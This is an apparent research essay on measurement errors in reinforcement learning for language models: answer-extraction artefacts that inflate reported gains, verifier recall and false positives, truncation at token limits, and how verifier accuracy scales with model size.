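If a base model doesn't write its answers where the evaluation program looks, its score will be too low and RL will seem to achieve more than it did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely read papers on RL for language models. Most of the papers reported scores for the models before RL that were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the model's score after RL was lower than its score before RL when properly evaluated.

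Formatting was only one possible cause, along with sampling temperature, output limits and worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues also took their corrected baselines from other people's evaluations. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, so the essay gives good reason to doubt the size of the gains but doesn't show how much of them would remain.

A gain from rewarding format alone doesn't prove that the model needed to learn the format. Lyu cites an experiment in which a reward for producing any box, whatever its contents, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. But random rewards also raised the score in that work, by 21.4 points according to the abstract that Chandak and colleagues quote.

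Lyu avoids these problems by scoring the same stored outputs twice. One score comes from an extractor $h$ copied from public evaluation code, and the other from a fixed extractor $\omega$ that accepts an answer either in a box or stated in the text. Each extractor gives a gain from RL:

$$g_h = \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{RL}, h) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{base}, h), \qquad g_\omega = \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{RL}, \omega) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{base}, \omega)$$

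The share of the gain due to formatting is $(g_h - g_\omega)/g_h$. On one question about average speed, for instance, the base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the RL model put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks only the RL model's answer correct.

Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the apparent benefit of RL depended almost entirely on the extractor.

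| Where the extractor looks | Gain credited to RL |
|---|---|
| Box only | +30.6 points |
| Box or stated answer (Lyu's fixed extractor) | +9.8 points |
| Box, then letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 point |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the RL model's. When language models read 80 responses from each in place of the extractor, the base and RL models both scored 90%.

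Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Lyu attributes 82% of the larger gain to formatting. That share was 77% when language models read the responses and 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer, but only 56% for the public extractor that also searched the text for letters.

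These models had trained on mathematics, so the benchmarks tested whether the training carried over to other subjects. On mathematics, the base models already boxed nearly all their readable answers, and extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. Chang and colleagues found a sharply different result on GSM8K, perhaps because the two studies used different prompts and scorers. The formatting share clearly varies, so one can't subtract the same share from every published RL result. Lyu doesn't apply the 82% to the developers' own results either, because the developers' evaluation script also reads letters in the text.

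The result also did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B, which a different group had trained with another RL recipe, formatting accounted for 2.1% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to. Lyu had said before running this test that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The test cannot establish that size caused the difference, because the recipe also changed and this is only one pair of models.

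### Recognising the answer

A correct, well-formatted answer is still marked wrong if the program fails to match it to the reference. Huang and colleagues measured this separately, using 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets used for RL. Four models wrote 8,000 responses in total, and GPT-4o judged whether each extracted answer matched the reference. Because GPT-4o saw the answer after extraction, the test mainly measures comparison.

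The table shows each rule-based verifier's recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. General science is a fifth dataset, outside the four-dataset average.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

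Precision on the maths datasets was at least 99%, except for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, where it was 98.8%. One of the wrongful rejections was on a question about the number of points where a polygon's diagonals intersect. The reference answer was a binomial coefficient, and the response had it written out as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$.

Huang and colleagues give an average recall of 86% in one place and 92% in another. The 86% matches the average for VERL, a simple program based mainly on matching strings, while the 92% is for Math-Verify, averaged over two long-reasoning models. The 14% error rate that other papers quote from this study is therefore close to the worst case among the three programs, and better software halves it.

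However, better software still makes more errors on harder datasets. Math-Verify rejected 5% of the answers that GPT-4o labeled correct on MATH and 12% on Skywork-OR1. Some of these rejections may have been right, because GPT-4o's labels were less reliable on Skywork-OR1. When two people checked 1,000 of the labels, agreement was very high overall (a kappa of 0.93), but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 on MATH to 0.97 on Skywork-OR1. If 3% of the Skywork-OR1 answers that GPT-4o labeled correct were wrong, and Math-Verify rejected them all, its true false negative rate there would be nearer 9% than 12%, which would narrow the gap with MATH but not close it.

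### Stronger models or harder questions?

Math-Verify's recall was also lower for the two long-reasoning models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complex questions that only stronger models solve. Their explanation is plausible, but a model's strength could also affect recall by changing how the model writes its answer to the same question.

To separate these effects, let $w_t$ be the share of a model's correct answers that belong to question type $t$, and $e_t$ the rate at which the verifier rejects that model's correct answers of that type. The difference in false negative rate between a strong model $S$ and a weak model $W$ is then:

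$$\mathrm{FNR}_S - \mathrm{FNR}_W = \sum_t (w_{S,t} - w_{W,t})\,e_{W,t} + \sum_t w_{S,t}\,(e_{S,t} - e_{W,t})$$

The sum containing the difference in $w$ measures the change in which questions the models solve, and the sum containing the difference in $e$ measures the change in how they write their answers. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall in recall to the questions, but they don't report recall on questions that both models answered correctly, which would test this directly.

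Their other results show that recall depends heavily on the questions. When the same model wrote the responses and the same program checked them, recall was 95% on MATH, 88% on Skywork-OR1 and 47% on general science.

Writing style can also have a large effect. In the outputs from *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Math-Verify accepted about 95% of each Qwen3 model's answers on MATH-500, so the two models must have solved nearly the same questions. Yet replacing symbolic comparison with string comparison lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 22.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 18.2, a difference that the mix of questions can hardly explain. After training taught the smaller model to write more plainly, this drop shrank to 7.3 points on the same questions.

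The trend with strength is also less regular than Huang and colleagues suggest. Math-Verify's recall averaged 93% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model and 92% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models together. If that combined average weights the models equally, recall for the smaller one was about 91%, so the stronger model was no harder to check. A difference this small could be chance, but it means the evidence for the trend comes mostly from comparing long-reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones, which differ in how they learned to write as well as in how much they can solve.

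I therefore expect false negatives to rise when a stronger policy is given harder questions, but not simply because the policy is stronger. They could fall if a developer keeps the same questions and trains the policy to write plain answers.

### Strict formats and free reasoning

Requiring a strict answer format can prevent extraction errors, but it can also make models less accurate. Molfese and colleagues, who tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, report that regular expressions nearly matched human readers when a format was required, but that free-form text helps models reason.

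Many of the models in MathIF lost a good deal of accuracy when Fu and colleagues added constraints. The share of problems solved fell from 52.9% to 31.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but only from 72.6% to 70.0% for Qwen3-32B, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B improved slightly. Larger models didn't always lose less, since the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama lost 17 points. Restrictions on a whole response are also more demanding than a request to box the answer. And because Fu and colleagues required an exact match with the reference, some of the apparent loss may be checking error. For example, a model that has to avoid commas can't write a pair of coordinates in the usual way.

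Applying the format only to the end of the response should avoid most of this loss. Lyu prompts the model to reason step by step and then put a single letter in a box, which leaves the reasoning unrestricted. Fu and colleagues also found that models that use markers to separate their reasoning from their final answer usually followed instructions better than models of similar size that don't. Only four of the 23 models lacked these markers, and those four differed from the rest in other ways, so the markers may not be the cause. Asking for shorter reasoning also improved compliance but made the answers less accurate.

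A box fixes only the answer's location, so to make comparison easier, the prompt also has to restrict how the model writes the answer, for example by asking for a fraction in lowest terms or an angle in radians. This works well when the developer knows in advance what kind of answer each question needs. AIME avoids the problem by using only whole-number answers. Replacing string comparison with symbolic comparison raised Qwen3-14B's score by only 3.3 points on AIME, compared with 22.8 on MATH-500. A developer could train only on questions with whole-number answers, but the model would then not be trained on problems whose answers are intervals, formulas or phrases.

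## What does the length of the output do to error rates?

Even if a policy's boxed answers are always plain whole numbers, it gets no reward when a response runs out of tokens before the box. Long responses also contain more wrong answers that an extractor can pick up and more text that a learned verifier can misinterpret. Hard problems tend to produce long responses, so length can appear to cause errors that come from difficulty.

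### Responses that hit the token limit

Training runs cap the length of each response to save computation. When a response reaches the cap, generation stops, the extractor usually finds no answer, and the reward is 0. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened to Qwen3.5-4B, before any further RL, on AIME, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

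| Token limit | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 100% | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| 8k | 95.0% | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| 16k | 66.7% | 16.7% | 70.9% |
| 32k | 33.3% | 0.5% | 51.8% |
| 64k | 6.7% | 0% | 45.1% |

Training pushes the policy away from the reasoning in a truncated response, even though that reasoning may have been sound. This isn't strictly a false negative, since the response contains no correct answer for the verifier to reject.

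Zavidnyi and colleagues tested how often the model could already have answered when its response was truncated. They closed the reasoning, added a cue for the answer and allowed a short continuation. With a 4k limit, this raised accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond but by 8.9 on AIME. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing could explain about 24 of the 56 points. The rest suggests that the model had often found the answer and kept reasoning. On AIME, most truncated responses were not yet close to an answer.

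Training with GRPO under an 8k limit taught the model to stop early. The table shows how AIME accuracy changed from the original model.

| Training | Tested at 8k | Tested at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, reward of 0 for truncated responses | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| The same, with an extra penalty near the limit | +35.0 points | −28.8 points |
| Easier questions (GSM8K), reward of 0 for truncated responses | +11.6 points | −6.8 points |

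An evaluation at the training limit would have shown the gain but not the loss. The zero reward may not be the only cause of the loss, because fine-tuning on artificially shortened solutions, without RL, had the same effect. The loss was small on GPQA-Diamond, where a model trained with an 8k limit scored 2.2 points below the original at 64k and used less than half as many tokens.

Some developers deliberately set a low limit on output length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens and reports a 71% improvement in token efficiency with an average loss of 1.6 points. The loss was disproportionately large on harder tasks such as AIME. *PAEC* (2026), which used a limit of 3,072 tokens, found that the truncation rate can fall during training without any change to the verifier, because the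 policy learns to write less.

### Penalising, masking or forcing an answer

*DAPO* (2025), an openly published RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats the usual punishment for truncation as noise in the reward. It offers two alternatives. One is to mask truncated responses, so that they contribute nothing to the update. The other is to add a penalty that grows gradually as a response of length $|y|$ nears the limit $L_{\max}$:

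$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

In DAPO's runs, $L_{\max}$ was 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$, the width of the penalty zone, was 4,096. Before the length penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that ends at the limit earns 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

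Masking truncated responses, instead of giving them a reward of 0, changes the training signal. Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct, 4 are wrong and 8 are truncated. With a reward of 0 for truncation, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong or truncated response −0.58. Masking removes the 8 truncated responses from the loss. If the software also leaves them out of the group's average, the correct responses get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

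Masking raised DAPO's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from later work that masking truncated responses helps at short token limits but not at long ones. One source of that pattern, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), found substantial benefits with a limit of 8k tokens but limited ones at 20k, where masking also made responses longer. But DAPO gained 6 points from masking with a limit of about 20k. The number of tokens probably matters less than what the truncated responses contain. Penalizing them is a mistake if they are mostly sound attempts that needed more room, but if the model is repeating itself, the penalty is a useful signal that masking removes.

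Selective masking is meant to distinguish these cases. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, masked a truncated response only if it passed further tests, including one for repetition. Performance rose quickly and then fell when every truncated response was masked, but it was more stable and ended higher with selective masking.

*DLER* (2025) changes the normalisation instead. It reports that truncation increases the variance of rewards and biases GRPO's advantages, and that estimating the variance over a whole batch rather than within each group reduces the damage. Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried forcing an answer from truncated responses during training. This largely prevented the loss of accuracy at high budgets but also removed most of the gain at 8k. None of the methods they tested kept both the full gain at 8k and the original model's accuracy at high budgets.

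Length also affects how much a wrong verdict changes the policy. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response first, so every response has equal weight, and a wrong verdict on a 10,000-token response affects each token a tenth as much as one on a 1,000-token response. DAPO weights every token equally. This keeps the penalty per token from shrinking in long, rambling responses, but it also gives a wrong verdict on the longer response ten times the total weight of one on the shorter response.

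### Longer responses are more often wrong

Truncation is a smaller problem than it would be if long responses were usually right. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compared the lengths of correct and incorrect responses across six maths benchmarks. Longer responses were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses near the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, as expected, but the trend also held for complete responses well below the limit. It appeared in models trained by RL and by supervised fine-tuning, and was stronger in the RL-trained models.

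Difficulty alone could produce this pattern, because hard questions lead to both long responses and wrong answers. A fairer test compares several responses from one model to the same question. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) cites such a comparison, in which both very short and very long responses were less often correct. So some of the link between length and error remains when the question stays fixed, although the long reasoning may be a result of the model's error rather than its cause.

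The incorrect responses that verifiers judge tend to be longer than the correct ones. If a verifier is less accurate on long text, its false positive rate will rise more than its false negative rate. Comparing false positive rates on two models' responses can also mislead if one model writes more than the other.

### Several answers in one response

A long response may contain a boxed intermediate result, a withdrawn first attempt, or a check after the conclusion, so the extractor has to select which value to treat as the final answer. The reference answer is 12 in the hypothetical cases below.

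| Rule | Boxes 15, then corrects it to 12 | Boxes 12, then changes it to 15 | Boxes 12, then boxes 3 in a side calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first box | False negative | False positive | Correct verdict |
| Take the last box | Correct verdict | Correct verdict | False negative |
| Accept if any box matches | Correct verdict | False positive | Correct verdict |

Extracting the last boxed answer suits models that revise their work. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verifiers, describes an extractor that does this. Its human annotators followed a compatible rule, marking a response wrong if it derived the right result but then gave a different final answer.

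Of these rules, only accepting any match has an FPR that must grow with the number of candidates. If each wrong candidate has an independent 2% chance of matching the reference, a response with one wrong candidate passes 2% of the time and one with ten passes 18% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, a response that discusses every option would always pass.

Putting the final answer in a separate place removes most of the other text that an extractor could mistake for it. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) requires the final answer to appear between answer tags and extracts only the text between them. This works only if the policy uses the tags once, and only for the answer.

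A learned verifier can choose between candidate answers by reading the context. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *xVerify* on responses from 15 language models, and people checked every label in the test set. On the maths questions, the rule-based Math-Verify gave the right verdict 86.7% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter xVerify 96.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results of rule-based programs partly to the difficulty of finding an answer in long reasoning. But the gap also includes failures to recognise equivalent expressions, and the researchers deliberately rewrote some answers in the test set in varied forms. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what better extraction could recover.

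### Showing the verifier the answer or everything

*VerifyBench* better separates length from difficulty because Li and colleagues tested verifiers on the same responses, showing them either the complete response or only its boxed answer. Each verifier also received the question and the reference answer. The benchmark has 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the responses, which average 4,553 tokens.

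| xVerify, 9 billion parameters | Boxed answer only | Complete response |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Biology | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Physics | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| All four subjects | 89.1% | 91.0% |

Thousands of extra tokens didn't lower this verifier's overall accuracy. Judging by the subject scores, mathematics gained most, by roughly four or five points. Context may help when the boxed answer contains a symbol defined earlier in the response. Part of the gain may also come from the labels, since the annotators read the complete responses and used the reasoning to interpret the answers.

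The benchmark is less useful for showing whether the extra text changes the false negative rate. Its recall figures for two versions of xVerify are swapped between two tables, so at least one table must be wrong.

Every extraction error carries through to a verifier that sees only the boxed answer, but that verifier can't give credit for a correct number that appears only in the reasoning. Showing it the full output lets it repair a bad extraction, but it may then mistake an abandoned answer for the final one, and the policy has far more text with which to influence it. Showing it only the closing summary would be a compromise if the summary defines its symbols.

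The length of a verifier's output matters mainly when the limit is too tight. The Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models in *VerifyBench* reason before giving a verdict, so they never returned a valid one when limited to 8 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B scored 91.1%. The 9-billion-parameter xVerify, which answers directly, scored 91.0% with the 8-token limit and 90.9% with the 4,000-token limit.

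More reasoning doesn't reliably improve a verifier that can already answer directly. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before judging, its accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.0% on their main test set but fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on a second set drawn from new benchmarks. On the main set, the cost rose from $13.09 to $20.15.

### Checking every step

Comparing a final answer with a reference takes one judgement, however long the solution is. A proof has no short answer to compare, so its verifier may have to check each step, and the chance of a mistake then grows with the number of steps. If the verifier wrongly faults a sound step with probability $e$, and its errors are independent, it accepts a sound solution of $n$ steps with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ = 1%, it accepts 90% of sound 10-step solutions but only 37% of sound 100-step ones. To accept 90% of the longer solutions,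 it would need an $e$ of about 0.1%.

False alarms also reject flawed solutions, which makes the FPR look better as solutions grow. Suppose a solution has one bad step, which the verifier misses with probability $m$. The verifier accepts the solution only if it misses that step and raises no false alarm on the others:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = m(1-e)^{n-1}, \qquad J = (1-e)^{n-1}(1-e-m)$$

With $e$ = 1% and $m$ = 50%, the FPR falls from 50% for a single step to 18% for 100 steps, but only because the verifier rejects more solutions of both kinds, sound and flawed. $J$, which measures how well the verifier separates the two, falls from 0.49 to 0.18. The same multiplication applies to a final answer with several parts. A verifier that judges each part correctly 98% of the time judges all parts of a five-part answer correctly only 90% of the time.

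Experiments on short chains show this accumulation. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025), Kim, Falet and colleagues reversed half the statements in artificial logic proofs of up to 13 steps and asked models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to label each statement true or false. The share of correct labels stayed nearly constant as the proofs grew, while the share of proofs with every label correct fell. On the longest proofs, the ordinary prompting methods failed to find all the errors. The models were small and the errors were planted, so the rates don't transfer to frontier verifiers. But Chen and colleagues cite similar weakness in natural text, where critic models and step-by-step reward models performed poorly at finding errors in long reasoning.

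The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms are independent across steps, which may not hold for real verifiers. Suppose a verifier misunderstands the notation in 5% of sound solutions and faults 20% of their steps, but never faults a step in the other 95%. Its average false alarm rate is still 1% per step, but it now accepts about 95% of sound 100-step solutions. Predicting the FNR on whole solutions therefore requires some measure of how the errors cluster, as well as the per-step error rate.

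Correlated errors also limit the benefit of using several judges. If three judges each had an independent 1% false alarm rate, a majority vote on every step would accept 97% of sound 100-step solutions. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

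## Do learned verifiers become more accurate as they are made larger?

Larger learned verifiers usually do better than smaller ones when nothing else changes. But most studies measure how much answers improve when a verifier selects them, and that gain can grow while the verifier's error rates stay the same. A verifier's training, and whether it reasons before giving a verdict, can matter more than a tenfold difference in size.

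### What a scaling law would have to state

A scaling law predicts some quantity from the resources spent on a model. For verifiers, that quantity should be an error rate, and a complete law would cover both kinds of error, since a verifier can lower its FNR simply by accepting more of everything. A law for the FPR might look like this:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(C) = a\,C^{-b} + c$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on the verifier, $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to measurements, and $c$ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, perhaps because some questions are ambiguous. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times the compute would halve the part of the FPR above the floor.

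The constants in a scaling law for verifiers would hold only for a particular set of responses, because stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes. A fair test therefore keeps the questions and the generator fixed while scaling up the verifier. It also has to specify whether the added compute goes to pretraining, to teaching the model to verify, or to longer reasoning for each verdict. A law for verifiers that see a reference answer may not hold for verifiers that don't.

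### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, came closest to such a law, but for a different quantity. They asked whether a language model can improve its own answers by checking them without a reference. The model samples many responses to a question, judges each one, and discards those that it judges to be wrong. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

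$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = \mathrm{acc}(f \text{ filtered by } g) - \mathrm{acc}(f)$$

The generator $f$ and the verifier $g$ may be the same model. The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the largest gain possible on that question (1 minus the original accuracy), averaged over questions.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 60% of incorrect ones, and the generator produces 100 responses to each of two questions.

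| | Harder question | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 20% | 80% |
| Correct responses accepted | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Accuracy after filtering | 27.3% | 85.7% |
| Gap | 7.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Relative gap | 9.1% | 28.6% |

The relative gap is three times as large on the easier question, although the verifier's error rates are the same on both. For a question with pass rate $p$, the two measures are:

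$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)J}{pJ + \mathrm{FPR}}, \qquad \mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{pJ}{pJ + \mathrm{FPR}}$$

So the relative gap rises with the generator's accuracy for any imperfect verifier that is better than chance.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses per question and checked each response once. In some tests, the model scored a response by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct". In others, it wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. Other tests had the model compare responses in a knockout tournament.

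The relative gap rose with pretraining compute for some of these methods, notably the 1-to-10 score. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a different rate in each model family. They found no such trend in the absolute gap. The table gives their results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, where each model kept only the responses it scored 8 or higher.

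| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% |

The trend is clear, except that the 7B model falls below the 4B one. In the newer Qwen-2 family, the relative gap rose from 10.0% at 1.5B to 14.3% at 72B, while the absolute gap fell from 2.8 to 2.1 points.

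Each model in the table checked its own responses, so the generator improved along with the verifier. The relative gap would therefore have risen somewhat even if FNR and FPR had stayed the same. The relative gap adjusts for the limited room a strong generator has to improve, but it doesn't isolate the verifier's accuracy.

Song and colleagues also report that the smallest models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, can't improve themselves in this way. Their measurements clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" improved Qwen-2 0.5B by as much as 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B by as much as 2.3.

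Their cross-verification experiment is better evidence about size, because it varied the verifier while holding the generator fixed. In both the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, the gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute. With $p$ fixed, a larger gap on a question means a higher ratio of (1 − FNR) to FPR, so the larger verifiers were better at favouring correct responses over incorrect ones.

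Even this result doesn't establish that $J$ rose. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 60% of incorrect ones has a ratio of 1.5 and a $J$ of 0.30, while one that accepts 50% and 25% has a higher ratio, 2, but a lower $J$, 0.25. The second verifier is better for filtering a large pool of samples, where discarding a correct response matters little, but in RLVR it would penalise half of the policy's correct responses.

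When Song and colleagues instead kept the verifier fixed and made the generator larger, the gap shrank. They attribute this to the larger generator's errors being harder to detect, but the gap can also shrink because a strong generator makes fewer errors to correct, as on the easier question in the example.

It is doubtful that the trend extends to current verifiers. The experiments date from 2024 and limited both responses and verdicts to 512 tokens. Among instruction-tuned models, the trend appeared in Llama-2-Chat, which has only three sizes, but not in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct.

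### When a larger model can't check any better

The benefit of size also depends on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 6.5% at 0.5B parameters to 41.5% at 72B, but filtering never raised accuracy by as much as 1 point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between verifying facts and producing them, but its size depended on how much the model had been trained on each fact. They fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from each of four families, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. All eight learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. The gap closed with further training in most models, and the larger models generally learned faster.

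Davidson and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is more informative about error rates than the results of a selection experiment would be. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true statements accepted and the share of false ones rejected, and it equals $(1+J)/2$. When they continued training the models on unrelated facts, verification declined less than generation and settled at a higher level in the larger models. Size therefore helped preserve $J$, although two sizes per family are too few to fit a curve.

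Larger size did not prevent a different error, accepting outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training data never stated that the old answer had become false. A verifier without a reference answer could make the same error on any fact that has changed, and a larger model trained on the same kind of data probably would too.

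The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, so the wrong ones were answers it already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements, and they note that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Coverage in the training data may also explain part of the difference. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about events from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts, could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with the most coverage.

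On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, Song and colleagues found large gains from filtering only in a few of the biggest models, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than solving one. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy by 17.0 points, from 8.8%, and did nothing for the 7B model. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, while Llama-3 70B, which is the same size, lost 0.8. One could not have predicted these jumps from the smooth trend on school mathematics, and parameter count alone can't explain the difference between the two Llama models.

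### Comparing sizes directly

*Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of size. It compares verifiers of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same general and legal data. The verifiers were tested with best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N responses and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. The 70B verifier chose better answers on average across five multiple-choice benchmarks. It also gained more from the legal training data, since the 8B verifier had little advantage over general-purpose verifiers.

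The gains depended heavily on the generator. The table shows the relative improvement over a majority vote among 16 responses. An outcome reward model scores a whole response, while a process reward model scores each step, so it can also guide a search through partial solutions.

| Verifier | 3B generator | 8B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal outcome model, 70B, best-of-N | +4.46 | +2.22 | +1.20 |
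| VersaPRM process model, 8B, best-of-N | +2.94 | +0.16 | +1.56 |
| Qwen maths process model, 72B, tree search | +4.00 | +2.00 | −0.06 |

With the 70B generator, the 8B process model did slightly better than the 70B outcome model. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is little support in these results for the idea that a developer needs the larger model with that generator. A verifier's gain also depends on the baseline, and majority voting is hard to beat when there are few options. Voting works less well on a version of one exam with 32 options per question, and there verifiers of about 70 billion parameters improved on majority voting by 10% to 12%, even with the strongest generator. Romano and colleagues measured only selection, so their results don't give an FNR or FPR for either size.

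*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared much smaller models. Its verifier plans a series of checks, runs Python code for calculations, and examines the solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer. When the verifier selected from 128 responses to each MATH-500 problem, accuracy was 62.2% with a 0.6B model, 68.0% with a 1.7B model and 79.0% with a 4B model.

The last step, to 4B, probably doesn't reflect size alone. Zhang and colleagues say the comparison involved no training, but the 4B scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for their trained verifier. The 5.8-point gain from 0.6B to 1.7B is safer evidence, though it also measures selection rather than error rates.

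Across verifiers of different designs, size predicted accuracy poorly. The table shows each verifier's accuracy when choosing from the same pool of 128 responses per problem.

| Verifier | Size | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, outcome reward model | 70B | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-Small, instruction-tuned | 24B | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| DS-Distill, reasoning model | 14B | 69.4% | 36.7% |
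| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, process reward model | 7B | 70.2% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning model | 4B | 72.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained agentic verifier, based on Qwen3 | 4B | 79.0% | 53.3% |

On MATH-500, the 4B reasoning model beat the 70B reward model by 17 points before Zhang and colleagues added any tools or training. Outcome reward models typically learn from human preference rankings, which may prepare them poorly for checking mathematics. The AIME results are less certain because AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

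None of these verifiers had a reference answer. When a verifier has one, size seems to matter less for average accuracy, since the 9-billion-parameter xVerify and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 almost tied on *VerifyBench*. The two sizes of xFinder were also about equally good at ordinary extraction, but the smaller one was far more likely to invent an answer where there was none. Extra size may therefore mainly help with unusual inputs, which barely affect an average but could matter a lot if a policy learns to produce them.

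### Longer reasoning and repeated verdicts

A developer can also have a small verifier do more computation on each check. The agentic verifier generated 8,349 tokens per check on average, compared with 2,560 for its base model, and took 323 seconds instead of 119. It did better than the base model on all four maths benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, although the improvement reflects the combined effect of longer reasoning, tools and training.

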